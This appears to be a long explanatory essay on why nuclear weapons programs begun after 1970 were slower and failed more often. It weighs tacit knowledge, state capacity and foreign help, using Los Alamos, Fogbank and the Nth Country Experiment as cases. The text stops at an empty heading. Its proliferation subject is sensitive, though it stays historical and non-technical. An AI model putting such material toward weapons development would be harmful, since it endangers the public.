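# Tacit Knowledge and Organizational Capacity in Historical Nuclear Weapons Programs

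## What a nuclear weapons program has to do, and the words used about it

A nuclear weapons program is a state's organized effort to build its own nuclear weapon. The United States ran the first successful one, the Manhattan Project, during the Second World War and tested a weapon in July 1945. The Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India all started programs before 1970 and succeeded. Programs begun after 1970 took longer and failed more often, although governments and scientists had by then published much of what the first builders had to discover themselves. Scholars of proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, disagree about why. Their dispute is mostly about people and organizations, with physics playing a small part, and it relies on terms from sociology and political science that need explaining.

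### The work

*Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) divides a nuclear weapons program into three tasks: producing fissile material, making that material into a weapon, and fitting the weapon to something that can carry it to a target.

Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear weapon requires. Enriched uranium comes from plants that process natural uranium, and plutonium comes from used reactor fuel, which another plant has to treat. Either route means building an industry. According to Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the Soviet Union needed four years to create that industry, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken, even though it had stolen American documents to work from.

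Weaponization is the work of turning fissile material into a usable weapon. It involves physicists, chemists and specialists in materials and electronics. It also requires a test site if the program's leaders want proof that the weapon works. Delivery usually means aircraft or missiles, which a separate organization may develop.

A country can do well at one task and badly at another. In a debate on a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*), the reviewer Gaurav Kampani asks why Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles but failed with the bomb. North Korea's progress has been less uneven. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that it had assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026 and had enough fissile material for at least 90, so it had not yet turned all its material into weapons. The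 work continues after the first weapon is built. Warheads need costly upkeep, and Pakistan, which can already deliver them by aircraft and land-based missile, is still testing a way to launch them from the sea.

### The organizations that do it

Dennis's list of what a state needs to build nuclear weapons, which he calls incomplete, includes scientists, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions that can build and manage a large construction project.

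The Manhattan Project had to acquire these things in a certain order. When news of nuclear fission reached the United States, the armed services took little interest in a weapon. Serious work began only after Vannevar Bush and a new National Defense Research Committee arrived in June 1940. Bush funded research and had three committees of the National Academy of Sciences study whether a weapon was feasible. The third reported that one could be built within a reasonable time, and Bush took its finding to President Franklin Roosevelt, who gave initial approval in October 1941. The army later put General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon, in charge of bringing together staff and materials from across the country and coordinating with the British and Canadians. Dennis concludes that the bomb was a political undertaking from the start, since somebody had to persuade a government to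 pay for a weapon that might not work.

Later and poorer programs need the same functions. Laboratories do the research and check the product. Factories make the fissile material and the components. A procurement office buys what the country cannot make, often abroad and despite export controls, which are supplier states' restrictions on the sale of sensitive goods. Somebody has to finance all this for years without results. Secrecy makes the work harder because a hidden program cannot recruit openly, advertise its orders or ask outside experts to review its plans.

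### Knowledge

Some of what the staff need to know is in print. Explicit knowledge can be written down, stored and copied. Carrigan uses the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's definition of it as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols". Tacit knowledge is know-how that people and teams learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey. The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell".

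Amateur radio, a hobby of technically minded American men between the world wars, illustrates the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. A circuit diagram was explicit knowledge, which anyone who had learned the symbols could copy and send to a friend. Soldering a joint that held or working out what was wrong with a vacuum tube took tacit knowledge, which came from hours of practice. Dennis chose the example because the hobby was common among American physicists of the 1930s, especially experimentalists. Nobody at the time had experience making a nuclear weapon, but many people had tacit knowledge from neighboring fields, and the Manhattan Project drew on it heavily.

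MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge covers both what nobody can put into words and what nobody has yet put into words. Which of these is true of a particular skill can change over time. In the 1930s, physicists who wanted to build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often failed unless they had the help of a student of its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, even though Lawrence's group at Berkeley had published many papers about it. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimenters of the day, hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Firms can now buy particle accelerators for industrial use. The makers have built in much of the skill that a laboratory once had to supply, though buyers still need training.

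Tacit knowledge is best learned through contact with people who have it, which is one reason foreign contacts matter. Sensitive nuclear assistance is foreign help with fissile material production or weapon construction, as distinct from ordinary civil cooperation such as training for power stations and research reactors. This distinction is harder to draw for what scientists learn. South Africa sent students to foreign nuclear institutions in the early 1960s, some of them under Atoms for Peace, an American program for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Their training dealt mostly with civil work, but Carrigan treats it as a foundation of the country's later weapons program. She also finds that successful states almost never hired foreigners for any significant part of the work, and instead sent their own people abroad and brought them home.

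The best-known case of sensitive assistance outside government channels is the Khan network, the suppliers through whom the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology abroad. Libya was a customer, though Dennis doubts anybody there could have used everything Khan apparently promised to sell.

### Rulers, offices and experts

State capacity, a state's ability to plan, staff, supply and supervise large undertakings, is hard to measure. Hymans compared the speed of weapons projects with a numerical index of government capacity, which he called "really very crude" in his reply to the reviewers in McAllister and colleagues. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, had pointed out that the United States scored lower on it than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel, although no country has run a more efficient project than the Manhattan Project.

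Two further terms describe how a state is run. A legal-rational state works through offices, rules and professional careers that also bind the ruler. A neopatrimonial state works through personal loyalty to the ruler, with weak formal rules. A laboratory director in a legal-rational state keeps the post by doing the job, and a president must follow a procedure to replace him, whereas a director in a neopatrimonial state stays only as long as the ruler trusts him and may lose the post to a relative. Iraq's nuclear program came under the control of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, in 1987. The distinction derives from the German sociologist Max Weber. Hymans, who brought it into the study of proliferation, treats the two types as the ends of a spectrum, with real states somewhere between them and able to move.

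A personalist regime is a dictatorship in which one leader, not a party or an army, holds power. "Neopatrimonial" describes how the offices below the ruler work. The two often go together, but a state ruled by a party can also be neopatrimonial. Hymans and his reviewers classify Mao's China this way, with reservations.

Professional autonomy is scientists' and engineers' control over how their own work is done and judged. It matters to the debate because, as Hymans (2012), in *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, observes, scientific and technical workers run a weapons project from day to day, and the project tends to go as well as they are motivated to make it go. He asks three things of a government that respects their autonomy:

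- it gives them ample resources;
- it lets them control their own work process;
- it wins their emotional commitment, most likely through national pride.

The last of these requires the leader to be persuasive more than it gives the scientists freedom, so Hymans uses "autonomy" in a somewhat broader sense than the everyday one.

Polanyi had already tied autonomy to tacit knowledge. He feared state planning of science, which he associated with Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union and saw gaining supporters in Britain. He reasoned that if research succeeds because of personal knowledge, officials cannot have that knowledge, and only people who have done research can manage research. The argument had a political purpose. Dennis calls it conservative and anti-statist, and he keeps the concept of tacit knowledge without endorsing the politics. Even so, scholars who think skill decides the fate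 of weapons programs may be describing the same laboratory as scholars who think management does.

A ruler who gives his experts autonomy faces the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty a principal (the ruler) has in judging and directing agents (the experts) who know more than he does. Promising rewards or threatening punishment does not tell him whether the method his chief scientist recommends will work. Kampani holds that the usual remedy is institutional vetting, in which competent people with no stake in the answer check the experts' claims, much as Bush's three committees did. Secrecy removes much of that protection because a hidden program sits outside the bodies that would ordinarily examine it. Hymans's advice to leave the experts alone therefore seems safest where they have colleagues who are able and free to tell them they are wrong.

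### Five countries

Iraq, Libya, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea supply most of the evidence in the chapters that follow. Researchers distinguish states that "explored" nuclear weapons, by studying the option, from states that "pursued" them through a dedicated program. All five went beyond exploring. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts thirty-one states that at least explored the idea and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. The number that launched a program is less certain. One of the two institutes that published the paper gives seventeen, and the other, in its summary of the same work, gives sixteen.

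Start dates are even less certain. Jo and Gartzke, who compiled one of the datasets in this field, note that undeclared programs leave little or no clear information because they usually have to be secret. A civil program can also become a military one gradually, with no single decision that a historian can date. The table therefore gives approximate periods and marks as "disputed" the cases where scholars' dates differ most. The warhead figures are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

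| Country | Start of weapons program | Outcome | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1970s or early 1980s (disputed) | No weapon; the program came to a halt after the 1991 Gulf War | No nuclear weapons |
| Libya | 1970s | No weapon | No nuclear weapons |
| South Africa | 1970s (disputed) | Built weapons fairly quickly | No nuclear weapons; the government dismantled them in the early 1990s |
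| Pakistan | 1970s | Built weapons after a long effort | About 170 warheads |
| North Korea | 1970s or early 1980s (disputed) | Built weapons after a long effort | Around 60 assembled warheads, with fissile material for at least 90 |

South Africa is the only one of Bleek's ten that no longer has nuclear weapons. North Korea's entry is the most likely to go out of date. According to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026), the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, reported in November 2026 that the country had built another extension to its original enrichment plant within about six weeks. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies mainly on satellite images.

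### The rival explanations

Scholars have offered four main explanations for the slow and failed programs:

- Later programs could obtain the documents but lacked people with hands-on skill, and they lost years to trial and error.
- Rulers and weak institutions defeat their own programs, chiefly by interfering with the scientists and engineers.
- Programs succeed when foreigners supply the equipment, materials and training that the country lacks, and stall when they do not.
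- The pace depends on how badly leaders want the bomb and on how hard other states press them, through sanctions, inspections, alliances or force.

Few scholars rely on only one of these explanations. Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge slows a program without stopping it. Hymans told The Diplomat (2012) that export controls and inspections had had an effect in recent years, though he gave more weight to what happens inside the states. He also argues that foreign help does far more for a well-managed project than for a badly managed one, so the third explanation depends partly on the second.

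Political will is harder to account for. Hymans compared only dedicated projects because, he argued, a state that has gone that far already has a committed leader. In McAllister and colleagues, Fuhrmann objects that commitment still varies a good deal among such states, and that the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without the war. Hymans concedes the variation but answers that a leader's enthusiasm has mixed effects, as in China, where Mao's both helped and hurt the program.

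## Programs begun after 1970 took longer and failed more often

Most forecasters expected later programs to be faster and more successful. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "it is not going to be difficult, ten or fifteen years from now" for a government to produce nuclear bombs, even in a country with little industry. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, who had both worked for the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that any well-industrialized society with enough talent, money and determination "can join the nuclear club less than three years from 'go'", and that countries without a full industrial base, such as Iran, Pakistan and North Korea, might take "a little longer". Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) quotes both forecasts as the conventional wisdom of the field. The novelist Tom Clancy even thought a sufficiently rich individual could build a thermonuclear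 device in five to ten years, and the political scientist Graham Allison cited him seriously.

Forecasts of how many states would have the bomb were also inaccurate. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of up to 25 new nuclear states, but only nine nuclear states exist in total (Squassoni 2019). Yusuf (2009) surveyed predictions made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate, with most too pessimistic. But a prediction like Kennedy's can fail simply because few states want the weapon, so finding out whether building it has become easier requires looking only at the states that tried.

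### Hymans's count

Hymans starts from a list that the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way compiled, and keeps only dedicated projects, which *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013) defines as the result of a clear commitment at the highest political level to produce the bomb. He measures a project from the year of that decision until the first successful nuclear explosion or, in rare cases such as Israel and Pakistan, until the state puts operational weapons into service without a test. A failed project ends when the state gives up the aim.

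| Country | Start | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | Success | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Success | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | Success | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Success | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Success | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Success | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Success | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Success | 18 |
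| South Africa | 1974 | Success | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Success | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Open | 26 by 2011 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

All seven projects begun before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average according to Hymans (the figures in the table average 7.6). Of the ten begun in 1970 or later, three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. Six failed, and Iran's was unresolved.

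The later states started out knowing at least as much about nuclear technology as the earlier ones had. Most of them had run a research reactor for years before they decided to seek a weapon. The exceptions were Libya and North Korea, which both acquired a reactor soon after that decision. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had no such experience, and they finished quickly.

Hymans made four changes to Singh and Way's list, any of which could have skewed his result. He removed Argentina because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He added Yugoslavia, where President Tito gave a direct order for one in 1974, and Syria, whose project became known only in 2007. He also ended North Korea's project in 2009 because he regards its first test, in 2006, as a failure. The changes matter little, since restoring Argentina and dropping Yugoslavia and Syria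 gives three successes in nine late projects, compared with his three in ten.

### The three late successes

The 17-year average for successful programs begun after 1970 combines South Africa's (5 years), Pakistan's (18) and North Korea's (29). Only Pakistan's took close to 17 years, and South Africa's was faster than Britain's or France's.

The average therefore depends a good deal on North Korea. Without it, the average falls to 11.5 years. If the North Korean project is measured to the 2006 test, which Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, accepts as the country's first, it took 26 years and the average falls only to 16.3.

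Start dates cause more trouble. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that the first and last years of nuclear programs are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check their findings against alternative dates. Hymans concedes that all such lists are "quite unreliable", though he maintains that other lists show the same trends. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, make that check possible because they date programs slightly differently. If a government never declared its program, they date the start to when nuclear activity visibly increased.

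The length of South Africa's project depends on which start date is used. Hymans starts it in 1974, but Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, record that the minister of mining authorized research on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive in March 1971, and that a committee had begun studying the idea in 1969. Hymans counts India's project from 1964, although it too officially sought a peaceful explosive. Treating South Africa the same way would start its project in 1971, as Jo and Gartzke do, and make it eight years long.

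The date Pakistan completed its program is just as open to interpretation. Jo and Gartzke choose 1987, when A. Q. Khan strongly hinted that the country had the capability. Hymans counts 18 years, ending in 1990, and Pakistan did not test until 1998.

| Dates used | South Africa | Pakistan | North Korea | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hymans | 5 | 18 | 29 | 17.3 |
| Hymans, North Korea to its 2006 test | 5 | 18 | 26 | 16.3 |
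| Hymans, without North Korea | 5 | 18 | – | 11.5 |
| Jo and Gartzke, North Korea to its 2006 test | 8 | 15 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Hymans's starts, Pakistan and North Korea to their first tests | 5 | 26 | 26 | 19.0 |

The average for the early projects also depends on the dates used. Jo and Gartzke start Britain's project in 1941 and the Soviet Union's in 1943, and treat Israel as armed by 1966, eleven years after its project began. By their dates, counting to the first test in the other six countries, the early projects took an average of 7.9 years. The average rises if India's project is counted until it had a usable weapon. Our World in Data counts a country as possessing nuclear weapons only when it has a device it can deliver, so a test is not enough. Jo and Gartzke think India reached roughly that point in 1988, fourteen years after its test. Using that date raises the early average to 9.9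 years, compared with 11.5 for South Africa and Pakistan by Jo and Gartzke's dates. Without North Korea, the slowdown among successful projects can therefore shrink to less than two years.

North Korea might even belong among the early programs. Hymans told *The Diplomat* in 2012 that the country had been trying for at least 30 years, "but probably more like 50" (Keck, in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*). A start around 1962 would make it an early project lasting some 47 years. The early average would then be 12.5 years, and the late average, for South Africa and Pakistan alone, would be 11.5. But this was a remark in an interview, and *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* dates the start to 1980. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018) also supports the later start, placing the decision to go ahead alone at the end of the 1970s. Even so, the trend depends too heavily on this one date.

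### Early failures that the count leaves out

The decline in the success rate looks much more reliable. If the ten successes among Hymans's seventeen projects were randomly distributed, the chance that the first seven projects would all succeed is about 0.6 percent. But this calculation assumes his list is complete, and it may be missing early failures.

According to Hymans, Singh and Way apparently classed Yugoslavia's project as mere exploration because it never amounted to anything. Regularly coding failed projects this way would inflate the success rate of the early period as easily as that of the late one. Jo and Gartzke list five programs from before 1970 that produced no weapon: Germany (1941–45), Japan (1943–45), Sweden (1946–69), Taiwan (1967–76) and an earlier Yugoslav effort that ended in 1963. With those included, the early record is seven successes in twelve. Their late list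 has ten programs, counting Yugoslavia's second attempt, and three of them eventually succeeded. It omits Libya and Syria, and adding these makes it three in twelve. A gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the evidence that later programs failed more often is only suggestive.

It is debatable whether the five belong there. The evidence is a patent from an army research office for Germany, a defense institute that began gathering resources for Sweden, and a defense ministry proposal for Taiwan. None of these amounts to a commitment by the head of government, so Hymans's rule would probably exclude all three. Japan is a closer call, since Hideki Tojo, as war minister, ordered the army to speed up its program. Defeat in war ended the German and Japanese efforts within a few years of their start. Bleek, who set out to build agreement on such questions, lists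 plausible alternative codings alongside his own, and his total is close to Hymans's.

Applying the strict rule to both periods supports Hymans's argument, because it removes at least three of the early failures and hardly any of the late ones. South Korea's is the late project most open to doubt. Hymans dates its start to 1970, but a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* dates President Park's authorization to late 1974 and describes the aim as a long-term nuclear option.

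### Poorer states and interrupted projects

The states that went first were also mostly richer and more industrialized. In Hymans's figures, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took 4.75 years on average. China, Israel and India averaged 11.3 years, almost the same as South Africa and Pakistan, which averaged 11.5. Much of the apparent slowdown among successful projects could therefore come from a change in which states were trying, with North Korea accounting for the rest. Kaplow, a political scientist who fits statistical models of proliferation to one period and tests them on others, finds that the dynamics of proliferation have shifted over time, which is another reason for caution about directly comparing programs begun before and after 1970.

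Poverty alone does not account for the failures, since China and India were poor when they began and both succeeded. Hymans adds that the states that built the bomb had a lower average income per head when they started than the states that failed, and that Iraq spent about a billion dollars without getting a weapon. He accepts that the shift of nuclear programs from developed to developing countries matters, but attributes its effect to how those countries are governed.

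Interruptions also complicate the record, because the count measures elapsed time whether or not anyone was working. According to Jo and Gartzke, India's prime minister withdrew approval for its project in 1966 and did not authorize another until 1972, although scientists continued unofficially. North Korea formally renounced its program in a 1994 agreement with the United States that broke down in late 2002. Subtracting those eight years reduces North Korea's total to 21 years and the average for the later programs to 14.7. The deduction is probably too large, since Jo and Gartzke believe that North Korea kept working with enriched uranium.

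War and air strikes cut some of the failed projects short. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, and the 1991 Gulf War halted Iraq's program, so neither state had the decades that North Korea had. Hymans replies in his 2012 article *Botching the Bomb*, in a passage reproduced in Outside the Beltway's *Iran Nukes*, that only Iraq among the six failures had made much progress by the time it gave up. This is a good answer for Libya, which had 33 years, and Yugoslavia, which had 13, but a weaker one for Syria, which had six.

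### Later cases

Bleek's 2017 count still matched Hymans's ten successes. Iran has added to the evidence that these programs are slow. In 2013 Hymans reported that Israeli intelligence had pushed its earliest date for an Iranian bomb back to 2015 or 2016, but Iran had not built one by the end of 2016. The strength of this evidence depends on whether Iran was trying to build a weapon throughout, which Hymans leaves open.

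North Korea has changed more since 2012, when Hymans credited it with only "a bare minimum, non-weaponized nuclear explosive capacity". It now has dozens of warheads. Its project still counts as one slow success, so the averages have not changed, but a government that can tolerate thirty years of delay may still build an arsenal.

The late projects offer little evidence about the countries Reed and Stillman chiefly had in mind. Germany and Japan have made no dedicated attempt since 1945, and Hymans told *The Diplomat* that for highly advanced states such as Japan and South Korea the question "really does boil down to political intentions". The three-year forecast may be right for them, but it was far too short for Pakistan and North Korea, which took six times and almost ten times as long, respectively. Brazil, which Reed and Stillman named among the countries capable of it, gave up after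 twelve years.

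## The view that hands-on skill is the main barrier

One explanation for the slow progress of the later programs is that their staff had the documents but not the know-how. Carrigan and Dennis both draw on the case for this view in MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which MacKenzie reprinted with little change in *Knowing Machines* (1996). The article is as much about disarmament as proliferation. Conventional wisdom held that nobody could uninvent nuclear weapons, and one group of American scholars had compared their discovery to that of fire. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought this belief relied on a picture of science as a stock of written results that can only grow.

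Explicit knowledge is hard to lose, because once enough libraries hold a copy, only a social catastrophe would destroy it. Tacit knowledge lasts only while people practice and teach it. For example, some modern archaeologists have learned to make stone tools, a skill long extinct in industrial societies. They had to work it out for themselves, and nobody can be sure that they do it as the original toolmakers did.

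If weapons work depends on hands-on skill, a new program should struggle to reproduce a weapon even with the plans, and its version should differ somewhat from the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for these effects in the wartime history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, and in later programs. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories about how they worked, keeping to unclassified matters.

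### Los Alamos and its designers

The physicists who planned Los Alamos expected a small laboratory. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems. The first staffing plan provided for 43 people, including secretaries, and he enlarged it only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join, arguing that designing the bomb would be easy once the fissile material was available. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at the laboratory. More generally, practical jobs that the physicists had thought simple turned out to be hard and required a large organization with engineers, machinists and even an entomologist, who was hired because he was used to handling very small samples.

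By the late 1980s, weapons designers simulated nuclear explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed insisted that the programs only approximated reality and that using them well took judgment, meaning a feel for what would work and for when to trust the computer. One had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a good physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure nearer seventy. Dennis, who relies on this research, gives fifty as the number at the height of the Cold War, which looks too low.

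Judgment was also collective. Senior designers reviewed their juniors' work, and few proposals reached a test. The factories depended on the designers too. When a part arrived with a nick or a scratch, the factory often had to ask a laboratory whether it mattered, and designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, answered 150 to 200 such requests a month for each weapon system. Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who has worked at Los Alamos, goes further, describing tacit knowledge as something that groups exchange with one another. If he is right, a program whose designers and factories stopped dealing with each other could lose know-how without losing a single expert.

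The designers had an interest in stressing the role of judgment. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and they could defend testing by arguing that nobody acquires judgment without it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but answer that the minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and that the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim that the programs were enough. They have less of an answer to the fact that nearly all the interviewees had worked on advanced American weapons with small margins for error. They concede that a simpler weapon may demand less judgment. New nuclear states usually try to build simple weapons first.

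### Programs that had other people's plans

Livermore opened in 1952, and its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and one left the tower that held the device standing. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955. Few of its staff had designed a weapon before, and bad feeling between the two laboratories made it hard to learn in person from those who had. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos designs, so its failures may have come as much from ambition as from inexperience.

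The Soviet Union tried to copy the American bomb from a detailed description that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British delegation at Los Alamos, passed to it in 1945. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for seventy people, and an official questioned why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce the experimental work, since his team had to repeat the Americans' calculations and tests. The information did give Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

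More than twenty members of the British delegation had worked at Los Alamos, and several of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping to spare Britain the same labor. In 1944 planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By early 1952 the program had over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The veterans knew what the finished bomb should be like, but none of them had seen every part of the work, and they often did not know how to make the components. The work took five years by MacKenzie and Spinardi's dating, and the resulting bomb differed from the American design in several ways.

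Britain's program is evidence against the view that hands-on skill is the main barrier, because Britain had far more direct experience than the Soviet Union and still took longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute the delay to the reluctance of other parts of the British government to release skilled staff and to Britain's smaller budget for producing fissile material. Stalin's program had priority for all resources. In these two countries, priority and resources apparently mattered at least as much as personal contact.

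France and China seem to have had no close contact with anyone who had already designed a weapon, although Soviet advisers trained thousands of Chinese engineers in other nuclear work. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers among these advisers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". Both countries still built nuclear weapons, and the difficulties their scientists reported were mainly practical. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it. Dennis thinks the design barely affected the speed of Pakistan's program.

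This evidence is compatible with the skill thesis but does not prove it. A program's length reflects the time needed to produce fissile material as well as to design a weapon, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot separate the two. The histories they used were not written with their question in mind, so part of what the builders lacked may have been explicit knowledge of metallurgy or engineering that they could have learned from a book. Every foreign program they examined also seems to have succeeded at its first test, which is hard to reconcile with a very strong version of the thesis. (North Korea's disappointing 2006 test came after their study.) Three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb made the step faster than it had, so the need for new skill may be greatest at the start. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge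 plays an important role. They do not call it the main barrier, although later writers often use their work to support that stronger claim.

### Uninventing the bomb

The same reasoning applies to states that already have nuclear weapons. If they all stopped designing and producing them for long enough, perhaps two generations, the last experienced people would die without successors. Their drawings and reports would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover the skills, much as Khariton's team did. Nuclear weapons would then have been uninvented in what MacKenzie and Spinardi call "an important (though qualified) sense".

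This view needs substantial qualification. Even if weapons-building skills were lost, people would still know that a bomb could be built, which had been the great uncertainty before 1945, and which broad approaches had worked. Civil nuclear power and conventional arms manufacture would keep many related skills alive. Equipment makers have also built into their products some of the skill that the first laboratories had to supply by hand. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi added that their research did not rule out a crude device made fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts, as they thought South Africa had to some extent done.

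Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, turns the idea into a framework for disarmament. He treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, which survives only if a government keeps paying for and staffing it. The more of these a government takes apart, the harder disarmament is to reverse. The most irreversible disarmament on his scale would also include giving up nuclear power stations. Ritchie accepts that a disarmed state that wanted the weapon regardless of time and cost could probably build it again, so uninvention would make rebuilding slower and more expensive but not impossible.

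Skill can also fade in states that do not want to disarm. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought such an accidental loss quite plausible if testing stopped. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the American laboratories, described how designers tried to train successors after testing ended, to maintain weapons that none of them could test. Even choosing a new glue for an aging weapon could frighten the designers.

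### Fogbank

The United States has since had to recover a skill of this kind. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead for the Navy's submarine-launched missiles. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the production facility. Years later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began refurbishing the W76 and needed more Fogbank. Engineers and scientists at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee tried repeatedly for several years but could not duplicate the original component, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

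The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the problem in March 2009. In a passage quoted by Fox News, it found that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left. It also blamed management, because NNSA had foreseen the risk and drawn up a plan to deal with it but had not carried out the plan effectively. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was delayed by a year, and NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems.

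NNSA disputed the diagnosis. A spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the agency had not lost its crucial skills. In answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA called the difficulties with Fogbank normal for anyone starting to produce a complex material, though it admitted that retirements had made them worse. It said it had solved the problems and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

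Proponents of this view often cite Fogbank, which does show that a laboratory system with decades of experience can lose the ability to make a material. But the agency had kept few written records of the process, so the case cannot show how far good documents would have made up for the loss of experienced staff. Managers might also have avoided much of the delay by following the risk plan. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Government watchdog finds 3 issues disrupting US nuclear modernization efforts* reports that GAO later found other specialized materials whose production the agency had documented poorly and its staff seldom practiced.

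The United States did manage to make Fogbank again, which fits the milder position Dennis took in his 2013 essay for *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. He expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error and finish later. He calls the lack of it a "show slower". The delay is useful to an intelligence agency because it leaves time for diplomacy or economic pressure to work. Dennis therefore wants governments to pay as much attention to how a program acquires its skills as to blocking its purchases or sabotaging its equipment.

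He also warns that the necessary skills change over time, because manufacturers gradually build them into equipment, as they did with particle accelerators. An analyst who judged a weapons program by the skills needed in the 1940s could overestimate the delay.

### Three physicists and a paper design

The U.S. government tested the opposite view in the 1960s. Officials worried about how many more countries could build the bomb, and in 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown last country to do so. It asked three young physicists with doctorates but no weapons experience to produce a credible design using only unclassified information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they worked on it part-time for three years and submitted a design in 1967. After they gave a lecture tour of government agencies, a weapons designer told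 them that their bomb would have made an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima.

This result counts against the view that designing a basic weapon takes a long apprenticeship. The three had no senior colleague to learn from, and they finished in less time than Livermore's recruits needed to become useful. One of them, Dave Dobson, thought their great advantage over the wartime scientists was knowing that a bomb could work. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that every program after the first had the same advantage.

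However, the experiment left most of the work undone. Nobody built the weapon, so it remained unknown whether a workshop could have made the parts or whether the assembled device would have performed as designed. At Los Alamos and in Britain, these problems took up much of the time and most of the extra staff. The favorable verdict itself relied on the judgment of experienced designers.

The three physicists also had more help than the experiment's purpose suggests. They described each test they wanted to run in writing, and an intermediary took the description to Livermore's weapons designers, who calculated the result and returned it anonymously. A real newcomer would have to build the equipment, run the test and decide whether a bad result meant a bad idea or a badly run test. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees described that judgment as a matter of experience. The physicists didn't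 have to make it, because they received reliable results from people who had that experience.

Nautilus concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, and that the real limit was access to fissile material. The first claim may be right about designs on paper, but the second moves the argument to the industrial stage of a program, where skill might matter more.

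### Centrifuges without foreign help

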